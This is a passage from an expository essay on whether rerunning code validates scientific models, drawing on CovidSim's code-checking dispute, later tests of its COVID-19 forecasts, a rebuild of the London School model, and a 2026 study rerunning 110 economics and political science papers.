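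Whether 80,000 deaths is a large error depends on whether the option changed the average over many runs or only changed which of the possible runs the program produced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two runs follow the same curve and that chance puts one of them three days ahead. If deaths double every five days, the leading run has 2^(3/5), or about 1.5, times as many deaths on any given date during the rise. When the other run shows 160,000 deaths, the leading run shows about 240,000, a gap of 80,000, although both may end with the same total. Running each version with a few dozen seeds and comparing the averages would show whether the bug mattered for policy. Denim gives no such comparison, and in the first response that Denim quotes, Imperial simply assumes the answer.

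Denim also cited a report that the program gave different outputs on different kinds of computer. Such differences often come from rounding, and tiny ones can grow in a simulation where one extra infection can change the course of the epidemic. They prevent two machines from matching exactly but don't necessarily shift the average result. Imperial later reported identical output on Linux, Mac and Windows, and with four different compilers (programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run), as long as the seeds and the number of threads stayed the same.

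Denim thought that Imperial averaged many runs to cover up its bugs. Averaging is the normal way to use a random model, but Denim was right that it can hide some bugs, because a small effect can disappear among the chance differences between runs. Averaging doesn't remove the error either. If a bug adds 10% to every run, the average is 10% too high.

Two of Denim's factual claims look wrong. Denim wrote that Imperial ran the model on a single core, but weshinsley said it usually ran on 32. Denim also saw no sign of working regression tests, which rerun a program after each change and compare the results with earlier ones, and quoted a 4 April comment in which the team said it had not had time to devise a suitable test. According to weshinsley, by early May the team was running single-threaded regression tests on every change and testing the threaded parts by hand. Even good regression tests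 would not show whether the model was right, because they are the developers' own reruns of the code.

### Certificate 2020-010

CODECHECK (2020) published Eglen's certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. Eglen did the rerun with help from Kacper Kornet on "fawcett", the Cambridge mathematics faculty's high-performance computer, according to Eglen's department, DAMTP. They reran all the simulations using files that Imperial had prepared for the purpose. The files were meant to reproduce four of the report's tables, according to Imperial's archive record for them, *CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, 2020).

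Each simulation produced a text file of results. Ferguson had supplied two scripts in the statistical language R that condensed these files into two summaries. Eglen compared his summaries with Ferguson's and found them identical. He then pasted his results into Ferguson's Excel spreadsheet, and its pivot tables, which summarize the data, also matched.

Eglen also compared his results with the numbers printed in Report 9. These didn't match exactly. He found "small variations (mostly under 5%)" and the same overall trends. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* lists three reasons for the differences:

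- The program had become deterministic since March.
- The rerun used slightly different population files.
- The new results were averages of ten runs, whereas Report 9 had used a single run.

The identical summaries show that the released code, with the released inputs and fixed seeds, gives the same output on Ferguson's machine and on one in Cambridge. This is computational reproducibility in the strict sense, and it refutes the claim that the released program gave random answers. The differences of up to about 5% show, more loosely, that a revised program with revised inputs gives roughly the numbers that the government saw in March.

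The third reason is the most interesting, because Imperial itself advises users to run the model many times with different seeds. The result of a single run depends partly on chance. Suppose that single runs have a standard deviation of 4% around the long-run average (an invented figure). The average of ten runs would then have a standard deviation of about 4/√10, or 1.3%. The gap between a single run and a ten-run average would have a standard deviation of √(4² + 1.3²), or about 4.2%, and roughly three gaps in four would be under 5%. Chance alone could therefore produce the pattern that Eglen saw. The certificate isn't enough to confirm this, because the program, the population files and the number of runs had all changed at once. Running the March code ten times with different seeds could separate the causes.

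"Mostly" also means that some differences were larger than 5%. Neither Imperial's announcement nor Cambridge's gives the largest, so a reader who depends on a particular table cell has to check the certificate. The typical difference hardly matters for the decision of March 2020. Five per cent of 510,000 deaths is about 25,000, which is a lot of people, but a difference of that size would not have made an unchecked epidemic look acceptable.

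### The version that nobody outside had run

The certificate covers CovidSim as the team had revised it by late May. Eglen did not run the March program, which he called "private code". Denim had predicted that it would take legal compulsion to get the original released. This was close to what happened, as Imperial supplied the code on 9 July after a freedom of information request and an internal review of the university's response.

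The instructions that came with the code, quoted in one of the *BMJ* letters about the study by Rice and colleagues, say that repeating Report 9 exactly requires a licence for the commercial population dataset Landscan, a Windows machine with 32 cores, and the saved network file that Imperial provides. The technical discussion on GitHub explains why the file and the number of cores matter. Using the saved network skips the step in which threads raced, and having the same number of cores lets the program use the same number of threads, and so the same set of random-number generators. If the instructions are right, Denim was wrong to think that the original numbers might be lost, but anyone without the right machine, licence and file could not have reproduced them exactly.

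Graeme Ackland, one of the Edinburgh scientists who worked with Rice, told the letter's author by email that colleagues who had helped with the rewrite had "carefully verified" that it gave the same outputs as the original. This testimony is useful because those colleagues had access to both programs. But the published source the Edinburgh team cited for the agreement was Eglen's certificate, which compares CovidSim with the numbers printed in Report 9, not with the March code.

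A second letter objected that a rewrite can add or remove behaviour that shows only under very specific conditions, and asked for a wider set of comparisons. Rice and colleagues replied that Imperial had already run and documented broader tests during the rewrite, and that thanks to Eglen's "external validation" the equivalence of the two programs was not in question. Eglen's certificate doesn't support a claim that broad. Four tables that agree to within a few per cent are decent evidence that the two programs behave alike in the scenarios behind those tables, but little evidence about other scenarios, including any new ones that the Edinburgh team ran. The better check was to run both programs on the same range of inputs and compare the outputs. The Edinburgh team conceded that they could have requested the original code, but said that it would not have changed their conclusions.

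### How others reported the certificate

Imperial announced that its code had passed a codecheck and quoted Eglen as saying, "I was able to reproduce the results". The University of Cambridge adapted the announcement for its own website, adding that Eglen did not review the epidemiology that went into the model. That caveat matters to readers who have just learned that the model projected half a million deaths. The Cambridge version leaves out Imperial's three reasons for the differences.

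Other accounts were less precise. DAMTP wrote that Eglen had reproduced "the findings" of the model. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Institute Fellow Stephen Eglen's Codecheck initiative confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* noted that CODECHECK had certified a model that the media had criticised. *Nature* used the headline "Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts". These accounts are defensible, but much of the criticism had been about the quality of the code and the model's assumptions, and a reader could easily think that Eglen had cleared those too.

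Imperial itself went further in June, after Eglen had certified the code for Report 23. In *United States COVID-19 model passes Codecheck*, an article for the university's news pages, Scheuber and van Elsland wrote that the analysis "confirms the code's reproducibility and quality". Eglen had called the key findings reproducible in the certificate but had not judged the code's quality. Scheuber and van Elsland also recalled the "high-profile criticism" of the team and concluded that its code "continues to hold-up when subject to expert scrutiny". But the code for Report 23 is a separate statistical program, so rerunning it successfully does not test CovidSim.

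### What the argument over style could not settle

After 29 May it was no longer reasonable to say that nobody could repeat CovidSim's results, because an outsider had repeated them exactly on another university's computer and the revised program had come close to the printed tables of Report 9. Denim had called the program "unusable for scientific purposes" mainly on the grounds that its results could not be repeated. That argument no longer held, which left little support for the demand to retract every paper based on the code.

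The rest of the dispute was about code quality, which neither side could use to establish whether the projections were accurate. A well-written program with the wrong fatality rate would have passed all the critics' tests. A 15,000-line file with few comments makes errors more likely and harder to find, but it doesn't show that the calculation of deaths contains an error or which way an error would push the total. Carmack's clean results from code analysis tools don't show that the simulated people mix as real people do.

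A rough calculation is enough to check Report 9's estimate of 510,000 deaths for large errors. Rice and colleagues remark that nobody should have needed a supercomputer to see that a disease killing about 1% of those infected would cause hundreds of thousands of deaths in a population of 70 million. If three quarters of the population caught it, about 525,000 people would die, so a bug that had multiplied or divided the estimate by ten would have been obvious.

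Imperial used much the same reasoning in its reply in The Sunday Telegraph, arguing that the case for lockdown depended only on the scientific consensus that the virus spread easily and killed more than 0.5% of those infected, not on any mathematical model. This defends the headline number well, but it makes the program sound unnecessary. The government also wanted to know whether closing schools would help and when hospitals would run out of beds. Multiplying a population by a death rate can't answer those questions, and an undetected bug or bad assumption in the program's answers to them could have done real damage.

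Some of the assumptions were incomplete. The model in Report 9 did not treat care homes as separate places, although they later proved critical to the high death rates. According to one of the *BMJ* letters, Ferguson and others had noted the lack of data on such institutions as early as 2006, but did not mention the gap in Report 9. Imperial has since added care homes to the model. Rerunning the code could not have revealed the omission, because the program was working as written. An epidemiologist reading a list of the simulated places might have noticed it in a few minutes, if the list had been easy to find.

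Salmon pointed out that the Edinburgh and Imperial teams had used essentially the same data and code but had drawn different lessons about closing schools. Eglen's rerun could not settle this disagreement or show how well the model described the epidemic. Testing the model's fit required varying its inputs and comparing its projections with the deaths that followed.

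## Later tests of the CovidSim forecasts

Two outside groups compared CovidSim's projections with the deaths that followed. In October 2020 a team at the University of Edinburgh reported that the program could have given a good forecast. In February 2021 a team led from University College London and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, reported that the program's projections fitted the recorded deaths poorly. These findings are compatible because the teams gave the program different values for one input, the basic reproduction number.

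### A forecast with a higher R0

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone can still catch the disease. If R0 is 2.4, one case leads to about 80 new cases in the fifth round of infection, because 2.4⁵ ≈ 80. If R0 is 3.5, it leads to about 525. A higher R0 also means that stricter measures are needed to stop an epidemic. If a policy prevents 65% of the infections that would otherwise occur, each case infects 0.84 others on average when R0 is 2.4, and the epidemic shrinks. When R0 is 3.5, each case infects about 1.2 others, and the epidemic keeps growing.

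Report 9 used an R0 of 2.2 or 2.4 for its mitigation scenarios, which were meant to slow the epidemic without stopping it. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice and colleagues first reran these scenarios on a version of CovidSim from the beginning of June 2020. Averaged over ten runs, their totals were essentially the same as those in Report 9. Matt Keeling, an epidemiologist at Warwick, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9* that it was unclear whether they had simply rerun the code or had also examined its assumptions. In this part of the study they only reran the code, deliberately keeping the March inputs to recreate what policymakers had known at the time.

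They then compared the model with the real epidemic, using the scenario closest to what the government had done, in which schools closed, cases isolated, households quarantined and everyone kept their distance from late March. They timed the start of the simulated epidemic to produce about 15,600 deaths by 9 April and tried several values of R0. Those between 3.0 and 3.5 matched the official death records best. A good fit also required the epidemic to have begun earlier than Report 9 had assumed.

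Rice and colleagues conclude that CovidSim "would have produced a good forecast" with an R0 of about 3.5. They chose both R0 and the starting point in hindsight, after seeing the deaths, so comparing the forecast with recorded deaths tests mainly the shape of the curve from April to June. In their June preprint, *The long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* (Ackland, Rice and colleagues, 2020), they had started with about 10,000 deaths by the same date and preferred an R0 of 3.5. The best value therefore seems to depend partly on how the modeller starts the epidemic.

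The team also acknowledges that changes to other inputs could fit the data. For example, each case infects 0.8 others if R0 is 3.2 and lockdown prevents three quarters of infections, or if R0 is 2.4 and lockdown prevents two thirds, so deaths fall at the same rate. Growth before the lockdown could distinguish the two, but few people had died by then. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found the same difficulty in their own model. Several combinations of assumptions gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions but implied very different numbers of people infected and immune, which determine how large the next wave can be.

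Rice and colleagues write that the lack of better parameters in early March "is not a failure" of the model. That is fair to the program, but the government had received projections, which depended on the R0 that Imperial had chosen. Imperial's news report, Scheuber's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, does not separate the program from its projections. It quotes Graeme Ackland of the Edinburgh team, who calls the model "remarkably accurate" because infections fell during lockdown and rose again afterwards. Almost any model in which people catch the virus from one another would have predicted that. A harder test is whether a model predicts how many people died and when, and CovidSim did so only with a higher R0.

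### School closures and the later waves

Rice and colleagues also wanted to explain an odd result in Report 9, that adding school closures to other measures could increase projected deaths. In the preprint by Ackland and colleagues, the model projects about 260,000 deaths if the government isolates cases, quarantines their households and keeps people over 70 away from others for a few months. If the government also closes schools, the model projects about 350,000.

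Nobody in the simulation receives a vaccine, so the virus keeps spreading until enough people have caught it and become immune. The number of deaths then depends mostly on how old those people are. With schools open, young people catch the virus in a single wave while the over-70s keep apart from others. With schools closed, the first wave is small and leaves most people susceptible. When schools reopen in the summer, a second wave spreads among the young. The over-70s stop keeping apart about a month later, while the virus is still common, and a third wave kills many of them.

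Rice and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that children kept at home infect older relatives. Raising the household infection rate to an extremely high level changed the number of deaths very little compared with closing schools. This tests the result's robustness only within the same model.

Rice and colleagues found a mismatch between Report 9 and its own input files. The report describes "place closures" as including universities, but the released file for this scenario leaves universities open. A rerun uses the file as it stands, so Eglen's certificate for CovidSim, which rested on matching the report's tables, could not have revealed the mismatch. Finding it required comparing the file with the description. Rice and colleagues mention it only in a parenthesis, and their conclusions still say that closing schools and universities would lead to more deaths, although by their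 own account the scenario they ran did not test that claim for universities. Keeling worried that readers would apply the claim to the autumn of 2020, when universities appeared to be centres of infection.

The school result also depends on the assumption that the measures last about three months and then stop completely. The government was already reimposing restrictions when the study appeared. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh who was not involved in the study, told the Science Media Centre that the scenario was probably unrealistic and that nobody should read its result as a prediction.

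Such a result is hard to test against events. Epiverse-TRACE's *Modelling intervention scenarios* distinguishes a forecast, which describes what will happen, from a scenario, which describes what would happen under a certain policy, often months ahead. The school result is the difference between two scenarios, 260,000 deaths and 350,000, and Britain followed neither. Even a final toll of 350,000 would not have shown that closing schools caused 90,000 additional deaths.

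Comparing countries does not settle the matter either. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* covers 74 countries from 2020 to 2022. Its median estimates associate closures with fewer deaths in 65 of them, but in the United States and 25 of the 30 European countries the reduction is less than 10% or absent. For most countries, the estimates are too uncertain to show whether closures reduced or increased deaths. The estimates also come from a model, and they describe closures alongside each country's other measures, not the three-month programme in Report 9.

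### Varying the 940 inputs

CovidSim needs hundreds of inputs besides R0, and Report 9 gave most of them a single value each. The team led from University College London and CWI studied how much the projected deaths would change if those values were slightly wrong. CWI's *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in Covid-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) names Wouter Edeling as the study's first author.

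Edeling's team first ran the original, private program from March, which Eglen had not been able to do. They reproduced Report 9's results exactly, but only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and their attempts on a Linux machine failed. The exact match refutes Denim's suspicion that the original code might not reproduce the report. It doesn't show whether the forecasts were scientifically correct, which is the more important question, so the team did most of its work on the public version.

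The obvious way to test uncertain inputs is to run every combination of plausible values. With three values for each of 19 inputs, that would take 3¹⁹ runs, or about 1.16 billion. The team therefore narrowed the list in steps:

1. *Selection.* They counted 940 inputs. Many did nothing in these scenarios, such as the settings for vaccines. With advice from Imperial's modellers, they picked 60 that might matter and gave each a range, treating every value within it as equally likely.
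2. *Exploration.* They sorted the 60 into inputs about interventions, the disease and geography, and searched each group separately. A search starts with every input at its middle value and tries a few new values. A simple formula, fitted to the runs so far, predicts each new result. Where the prediction misses by most, the search adds more values for the inputs responsible, and then repeats the procedure.
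3. *Final runs.* The searches had singled out 19 inputs. The team varied all 19 together, with a budget of 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

Both scenarios combined school closures, case isolation, household quarantine and general social distancing. In the stricter one, R0 was 2.4. School closures and social distancing began when more than 60 patients a week entered intensive care and paused when the number fell below 15. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths for this scenario. When the team varied the inputs, the average projection was almost double that, and a few unlikely combinations gave five or six times as many deaths. Report 9's figure was near the lower edge of the middle 68% of results, so the same model would have projected more deaths roughly five times out of six.

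The looser scenario had an R0 of 2.6 and much higher thresholds for intensive care. A single run with Report 9's inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while some runs with other plausible inputs did so in under 200 days. A health minister who saw only the single run could have overestimated the time to prepare by a year.

The team then worked out how much of the variation came from each input. To do this for one input, one can hold it at each of its values in turn, average the results over all the others, and see how much the average moves. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one:

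- the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious
- the delay before people with symptoms isolate
- how far social distancing reduces contact

The last two depend on how people behave, which no laboratory could have measured in March 2020.

CovidSim also amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. On average, the standard deviation of an input was 19.5% of its mean. For projected deaths, the standard deviation was 61% of the mean in the stricter scenario, about three times the input figure, and 39% in the looser one, about twice the input figure.

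Rice and colleagues had found that varying only the random seeds changed total deaths by around 5%. Rerunning the model with the same inputs can show at most this 5% variation, and none if the seeds are also fixed. Eglen's summaries would have matched Ferguson's just as exactly if the latent period in the input file had been wrong by a day.

Even with all this variation, neither scenario fitted the recorded deaths well. The simulated epidemics began too slowly, which agrees with the Edinburgh finding that the real one had started earlier. Rice and colleagues had needed to change R0, but the team held it fixed within each scenario, so the calculated spread understates the uncertainty in that respect. The spread also depends on the input ranges the team chose. For one input, they allowed 20% either side of the usual value, but concede that 15% would have been as defensible.

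Report 9 mainly advised combining several measures because doing nothing would be disastrous, and these results don't overturn that advice. Most of the varied runs projected more deaths than the report had, which if anything strengthens the case for strict measures. The spread between runs matters more for decisions that depend on a specific number, such as how many hospital beds to prepare.

### Rebuilding the London School model

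The government was also taking advice from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, whose modellers treated R0 as uncertain from the start. In *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) divided 66.4 million people by age and by area, using 186 counties and similar areas, and modelled how many in each group were susceptible, infected, infectious or no longer infectious. They ran every scenario 200 times, drawing a new R0 each time from a normal distribution with mean 2.7 and standard deviation 0.6. Without control measures, the median projection was 350,000 deaths, with a 95% interval of 170,000 to 480,000.

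This model also has a certificate, *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008*, in which Eglen (2020) reports regenerating four figures and five tables from a preprint dated 1 April. The simulations took several days, with 50 runs per scenario, and the only significant change to the scripts was a file path. In the regenerated tables, the median without control measures is 370,000 deaths, with a range of 250,000 to 470,000. The June journal article cites the certificate as independent verification that its results are reproducible, but Eglen had certified the April version, and the article's numbers are different. Its use of 200 runs may explain some of the difference.

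Chattoe-Brown, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Reproduction as a Means of Evaluating Policy Models*, tried to rebuild the model from its published description. They deliberately wrote a different kind of program, one that follows each person individually instead of counting the people in each group. Agreement between the two programs would be evidence that the original results did not come from a programming error or a quirk of the modelling technique. The London School model treats each county as a separate epidemic, so the team could save time by simulating only Rutland, which has 39,697 people.

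The two models' results differed greatly in the first comparison. Some of the London School's runs produced no epidemic, while the rebuilt model always produced one. The team traced this to a bug in how the original code created the first infections for scenarios with control measures, which Watts (2021) describes in the rebuild's public archive, *A Covid Model's Agent-Based Reproduction*. Copying the first infections from the scenario without measures fixed the bug. The London School's modellers said they already knew of it and planned to publish a correction.

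A bug like this can make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten runs with control measures should each give 8,000 cases, but two of them never start. The average falls to 6,400, so the measures appear to prevent 1,600 cases that are missing only because of the bug. The median stays at 8,000, so anyone who looks only at medians, which Davies and colleagues mainly report, may not notice the problem. Chattoe-Brown and colleagues noticed it because they compared individual runs, but they did so only for Rutland, so their comparison does not show how much the bug changed the national projections.

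They had downloaded the code on 27 May, seven weeks after Eglen's rerun. The April version may have contained the same bug. If it did, a rerun would have repeated it and the tables would still have matched.

After the team corrected the bug, the two models agreed quite well on total cases, total deaths and the time to the peak, both without measures and with all the main measures combined. In both models, the time to the peak split into two separate groups when R0 was low and the measures were combined, an oddity that Davies and colleagues had not reported. But the London School's results fell outside the rebuilt model's 95% range surprisingly often, and many of the others lay near its edges. The team also left out several of the policies that Davies and colleagues had tested.

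The rebuild was less independent than the team had planned. The article did not give enough detail, so they consulted the original code. They also reused the London School's R0 values, infection dates, contact rates and hospital rates. In the original figures, 12.4% of hospital patients of every age die, and the rebuild applies that rate whether or not a patient is in intensive care. Chattoe-Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely to be true but copied it, because their aim was to match the model. The agreement on deaths is therefore no evidence that the 12.4% is correct, since both models used it.

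The work on Rutland also drew attention to an assumption that is easy to miss in the article, that nobody in the model infects anyone in another county. The London School's program starts the epidemic slightly earlier in London than elsewhere, whereas the first confirmed cases were in York and then Brighton. To find out whether this matters, someone would have to compare the simulated timing in each county with the real dates of early cases, because making two programs agree cannot show it.

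### Whether such models can be validated

No number of tests of this kind could show that an epidemic model is right, according to an argument Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made in *Science* in 1994. Their article, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, uses "verify" to mean showing that something is true, which is far more than CODECHECK means by it.

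Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a sum, the problem contains everything that affects the answer, so a proof is possible. Natural systems are open, because influences from outside the model affect them and nobody can measure all the inputs. If a projection fails, the theory may be wrong, or something the modellers left out may have intervened.

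A successful projection doesn't prove the model right either. Concluding that a model is right because deaths followed its projected curve is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Another model might produce the same curve, as Koenen and colleagues found, and two errors can cancel out. For example, a model that assumes too low an R0 and too weak a lockdown can still give the right number of deaths. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations can only partly confirm a model, and that models are most useful for guiding further study.

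The usual reply accepts the logic but holds that a model doesn't have to be true in every respect. A government needs to know whether the model is good enough for a particular decision, and people can test that if they say beforehand what the decision is and how large an error would change it.

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision it informs, as the figures from Davies and colleagues show. Without control measures, they projected a peak demand of 200,000 intensive care beds, with an interval from 61,000 to 370,000. The country had 4,562. Even the low end of the interval is 13 times the supply, so the model could be badly wrong and hospitals would still overflow. For their strictest lockdown scenario, they projected a peak of 4,900 beds, with an interval from 1,800 to 32,000. That interval runs from well below the supply to seven times the supply, so the model can show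 the danger of doing nothing but can't show that the lockdown would keep hospitals within capacity.

According to Rice and colleagues, CovidSim's timing of the national peak is uncertain by about five days, while its timing of an outbreak in a single town is uncertain by months. Nguyen (2024) argues in *Confidence in Covid-19 models* that modellers should not present raw output as direct projections when policy depends on it.

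I find the reply convincing for questions we can check against events, such as whether hospitals will run out of beds. It helps much less with the school result, because we have no record of what would have happened if Britain had kept its schools open. Oreskes and colleagues could also fairly respond that a model that passes a test under one set of conditions may fail under another. The Edinburgh team fitted CovidSim to a spring when almost nobody was immune and there was no vaccine. By the following spring, millions of people in Britain had been vaccinated.

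## Rerunning and reanalysing 110 economics and political science papers

CovidSim and the London School's model were single programs under unusual scrutiny, so they can't show how often an ordinary paper passes its rerun and still contains a mistake. The Institute for Replication, a network that organises checks of published social science, has examined 110 papers. Its leader, the University of Ottawa economist Abel Brodeur, and several hundred colleagues published the results in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. They reran each paper's code, tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, and recorded the coding errors they found.

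### The papers and the teams

Of the 110 papers, 79 are in economics and 31 in political science. All appeared in 2022 or 2023 in one of twelve leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Nine of the journals also have someone run the code before publication and compare the output with the article, so for most of the papers the institute's rerun was at least the second. The journals' checkers do not look for coding errors.

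Volunteers produced the 110 reports, 83 of which came out of "replication games", one-day events at which three to five researchers from the same subfield work on a paper, usually one they have picked from a shortlist of about five. The institute's board recommended people for the other 27. Work on a paper took 13 days on average. About 8% of teams spent more than 100 days, typically because they had found major problems and had to discuss them repeatedly with the original authors. Teams could have biased the results downward by seeking out weak papers, but only 3.6% said they had chosen a paper because they doubted its findings.

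Each team scored its paper from 1 to 10 for computational reproducibility, and Brodeur's team counted a 10 or a 5 as a pass. A 10 means the code produces the published numbers from the raw data. A 5 means the original authors supplied only a cleaned dataset, and the code produces the published numbers from that. A paper failed if some of its data or code was missing, or if the code did not run or gave different results. Broken file paths, missing packages and software requirements did not count as failures, because the teams fixed them.

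That rule allows for housekeeping problems, which seems right if the question is whether the numbers come from the data. Accepting a score of 5 is a bigger concession, because a rerun that starts from a cleaned dataset skips the stage at which analysts merge files, recode answers and drop people from the sample. Fewer than half of the packages included both the raw data and complete cleaning code.

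### 85% and 72%

More than 85% of the papers passed. The teams then changed the analyses. The main measure was how often estimates that were originally statistically significant at the 5% level stayed significant and in the same direction. Significance at this level means that a result at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The estimates stayed significant and in the same direction in 72% of their reanalyses, with rates of 71% in economics and 78% in political science. The rate varied much more with the kind of change than between the two fields.

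| What the team changed | Reanalyses | Still significant, same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Control variables | 973 | 78% |
| Main explanatory variable | 160 | 78% |
| Estimation method | 348 | 76% |
| Method of calculating uncertainty | 121 | 74% |
| Weights | 66 | 74% |
| Sample | 966 | 64% |
| Outcome measure | 96 | 45% |
| New data added | 370 | 87% |
| All reanalyses | 2,695 | 72% |

Some reanalyses changed two things at once, so they appear in more than one row. The overall 72% seems to include the 370 reanalyses that added new data, which test replicability rather than robustness. Without them the rate would be about 70%.

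The 45% for outcome measures is the most striking figure but one of the least certain, because it is based on 96 reanalyses, all in economics. The 95% interval would be about 35% to 55% if these were independent, but they probably aren't, since one team that redefines an outcome can produce many of them from a single paper. The 64% for changes to the sample, such as dropping outliers or a region, is based on ten times as many reanalyses.

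### A failed check without a mistake

A result can lose statistical significance even when nobody has made an error. Suppose a study estimates that a training programme raises weekly earnings by 20 euros, with a standard error of 10. The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is 2.0, just above the 1.96 usually required for significance at the 5% level. With another reasonable set of controls, the estimate is still 20 euros but the standard error is 11. The t-statistic falls to 1.8, and the check counts as failed even though the estimate is the same.

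Many of the failures may be of this kind, because the median reanalysed effect was 99% as large as the original. Some are not, because in 9% of the reanalyses the effect was half the original size or less, and in 6% it changed direction.

Redefining the outcome can also discard information, as when some teams replaced a continuous outcome with a yes-or-no variable. If earnings follow a bell curve and an analyst records only whether each person earns more than the median, the t-statistic typically drops by about a fifth, for example from 2.3 to 1.8. The new analysis may also answer a slightly different question than the original paper did.

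Some of the original authors objected along these lines. After the institute mediated, they and the teams still disagreed over 23% of the papers, mostly about whether a reanalysis was valid. According to the supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, some teams wrote no analysis plan in advance and virtually all the others departed from theirs, because they could not tell what was feasible until they opened the files. A team could therefore have favoured checks that the original results failed, although the institute warned against this.

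The objection doesn't explain why t-statistics in the original papers bunch just above the threshold for significance, since worse or noisier reanalyses would not have caused that. The bunching disappears in the reanalyses. It looks as if some authors tried several analyses and kept one that crossed the threshold, or as if journals preferred papers that did. Brodeur's team estimates that a result that was not significant was only 17% as likely to be published as a highly significant one. One failed check is weak evidence that an estimate is wrong, but if the original t-statistic was 2.0, a reader has good reason to ask how many other analyses the authors ran.

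### Experienced teams found less robustness

The 72% also depends on who did the checking. Six groups of the project's co-authors separately analysed its database, each choosing its own measure of coding experience and its own statistical model. More experience was associated with less robustness in 86% of their estimates, and significantly so in 43%. None of the estimates in the other direction was statistically significant. Brodeur's team suggests that experienced coders are better at spotting fragile results. If so, the 72% would probably have been lower if equally experienced teams had checked every paper.

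This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. All six groups used the same data, so their agreement shows only that the pattern doesn't depend on one group's choices. Papers weren't randomly assigned to teams, and experienced teams may have run different kinds of checks. The pattern probably isn't due to experienced teams choosing papers they distrusted, because the less experienced teams tended to do that. If the explanation is right, a beginner's checks are a fairly easy test for a paper to pass.

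### Errors that the rerun repeated

The teams also found coding errors in 26 of the 110 papers, about a quarter. The share was 26% in economics and 16% in political science, perhaps because economists' packages contain more lines of code. Brodeur's team counted only errors that could have affected a paper's claims, which excluded missing packages, broken paths and the mistakes in copying numbers into the article found in 13 papers. The most common errors involved control variables (10 papers) and the sample (8 papers). Not all of the errors changed a paper's conclusions, but the serious ones included code that mislabelled who had received the treatment and code that used a different statistical method from the one the article described.

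Unlike the robustness checks, the errors caused little argument. By the end, no original author disputed that an error existed, though some disputed its importance. The true share of papers with errors is probably above a quarter, because teams will have missed some and often had no raw data to check. Brodeur's team left the errors out of the 72% calculation.

Another serious error was large-scale duplication of observations, and researchers at the institute's games in Oslo found a clear case. In 1980 El Salvador's military seized the land of owners who held more than 500 hectares and gave it to cooperatives of the labourers who worked it. The economist Eduardo Montero compared properties on either side of the 500-hectare line, and reported in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022 that cooperative workers had higher and more equal incomes. Kjelsrud, Kotsadam and Rogeberg (2023), in *Cooperative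 Property Rights and Development*, ran Montero's code and got the published results, but then noticed repeated rows in the data file. They compared the file with the original household survey and established that three-quarters of the observations were duplicates. Removing them reduced the larger of Montero's two samples from 4,770 workers to 1,146.

Duplicates make an estimate look more precise than it is. If each of 1,000 people appears four times and the software treats the copies as different people, the standard error halves and a t-statistic of 1.3 becomes 2.6, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. The duplication in Montero's data was uneven, so it could also distort the estimate itself. When Kjelsrud and colleagues removed the copies, the income gain fell by three-quarters in the larger sample and became a loss in the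 smaller one. Neither figure was statistically significant.

A second mistake was that the code did not match the article. According to the article, Montero measured inequality only on properties where the survey covered at least five people, but the code for the main inequality analysis did not apply this rule. In 29% of cases, the survey covered only one person on a property in a given year, and the code recorded perfect equality because a single income has no spread. With the rule applied and the duplicates removed, the larger sample had 70 cases left. Only one of them was above the 500-hectare line, which is too few to compare the two groups.

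Rerunning the code on another computer would have repeated both mistakes, and adding or dropping control variables would not have removed the duplicates. Finding the mistakes required looking at the rows of data and reading the code alongside the article. The paper's other main result, about which crops the cooperatives grew more productively, did not depend on these data. Montero's *Erratum* (2023) appeared in the same journal. FORRT's *Cooperative Property Rights and Development*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "computationally reproducible, robustness challenges". "Robustness challenges" understates the problem, because counting the same worker several times is not one of the reasonable choices that a robustness check varies.

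One team did uncover a problem through a rerun, more or less by accident. They used a different version of the statistical language R from the original authors and could not reproduce about half of the paper's main claims, because R's developers had changed the default way of generating random numbers. With the original version, the rerun would presumably have matched. A claim that depends on which random numbers the computer draws is a poor one, and the original authors could have discovered the problem by trying a few different seeds.

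Some teams also rewrote the analysis, either in other software or without looking at the original code. Of 23 such attempts, 10 gave identical numbers, 10 showed minor differences and 3 showed major ones.

### What a pass implies for one paper

Of the 94 or so papers that passed their rerun, between 11% and 28% contained a coding error that somebody later found. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* does not break the coding errors down by whether the paper passed, but at most 16 papers failed, so at least 10 of the 26 papers with errors must have passed, and all 26 may have.

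The earlier calculation with a hypothetical reader assumed that a wrong result still matches with probability 0.80. The same totals allow a rough check of that guess, because they imply that between 38% and 100% of the papers with coding errors passed. A paper with a coding error can still have the right conclusion, so this isn't quite the same quantity, but 0.80 doesn't look unreasonably high.

The 72% is a share of reanalyses, not the probability that a particular paper's main claim is true. Some teams ran only a few reanalyses, while one report contributed 421. Because the 85% is a share of papers, multiplying the two percentages to get 61% doesn't produce a meaningful probability.

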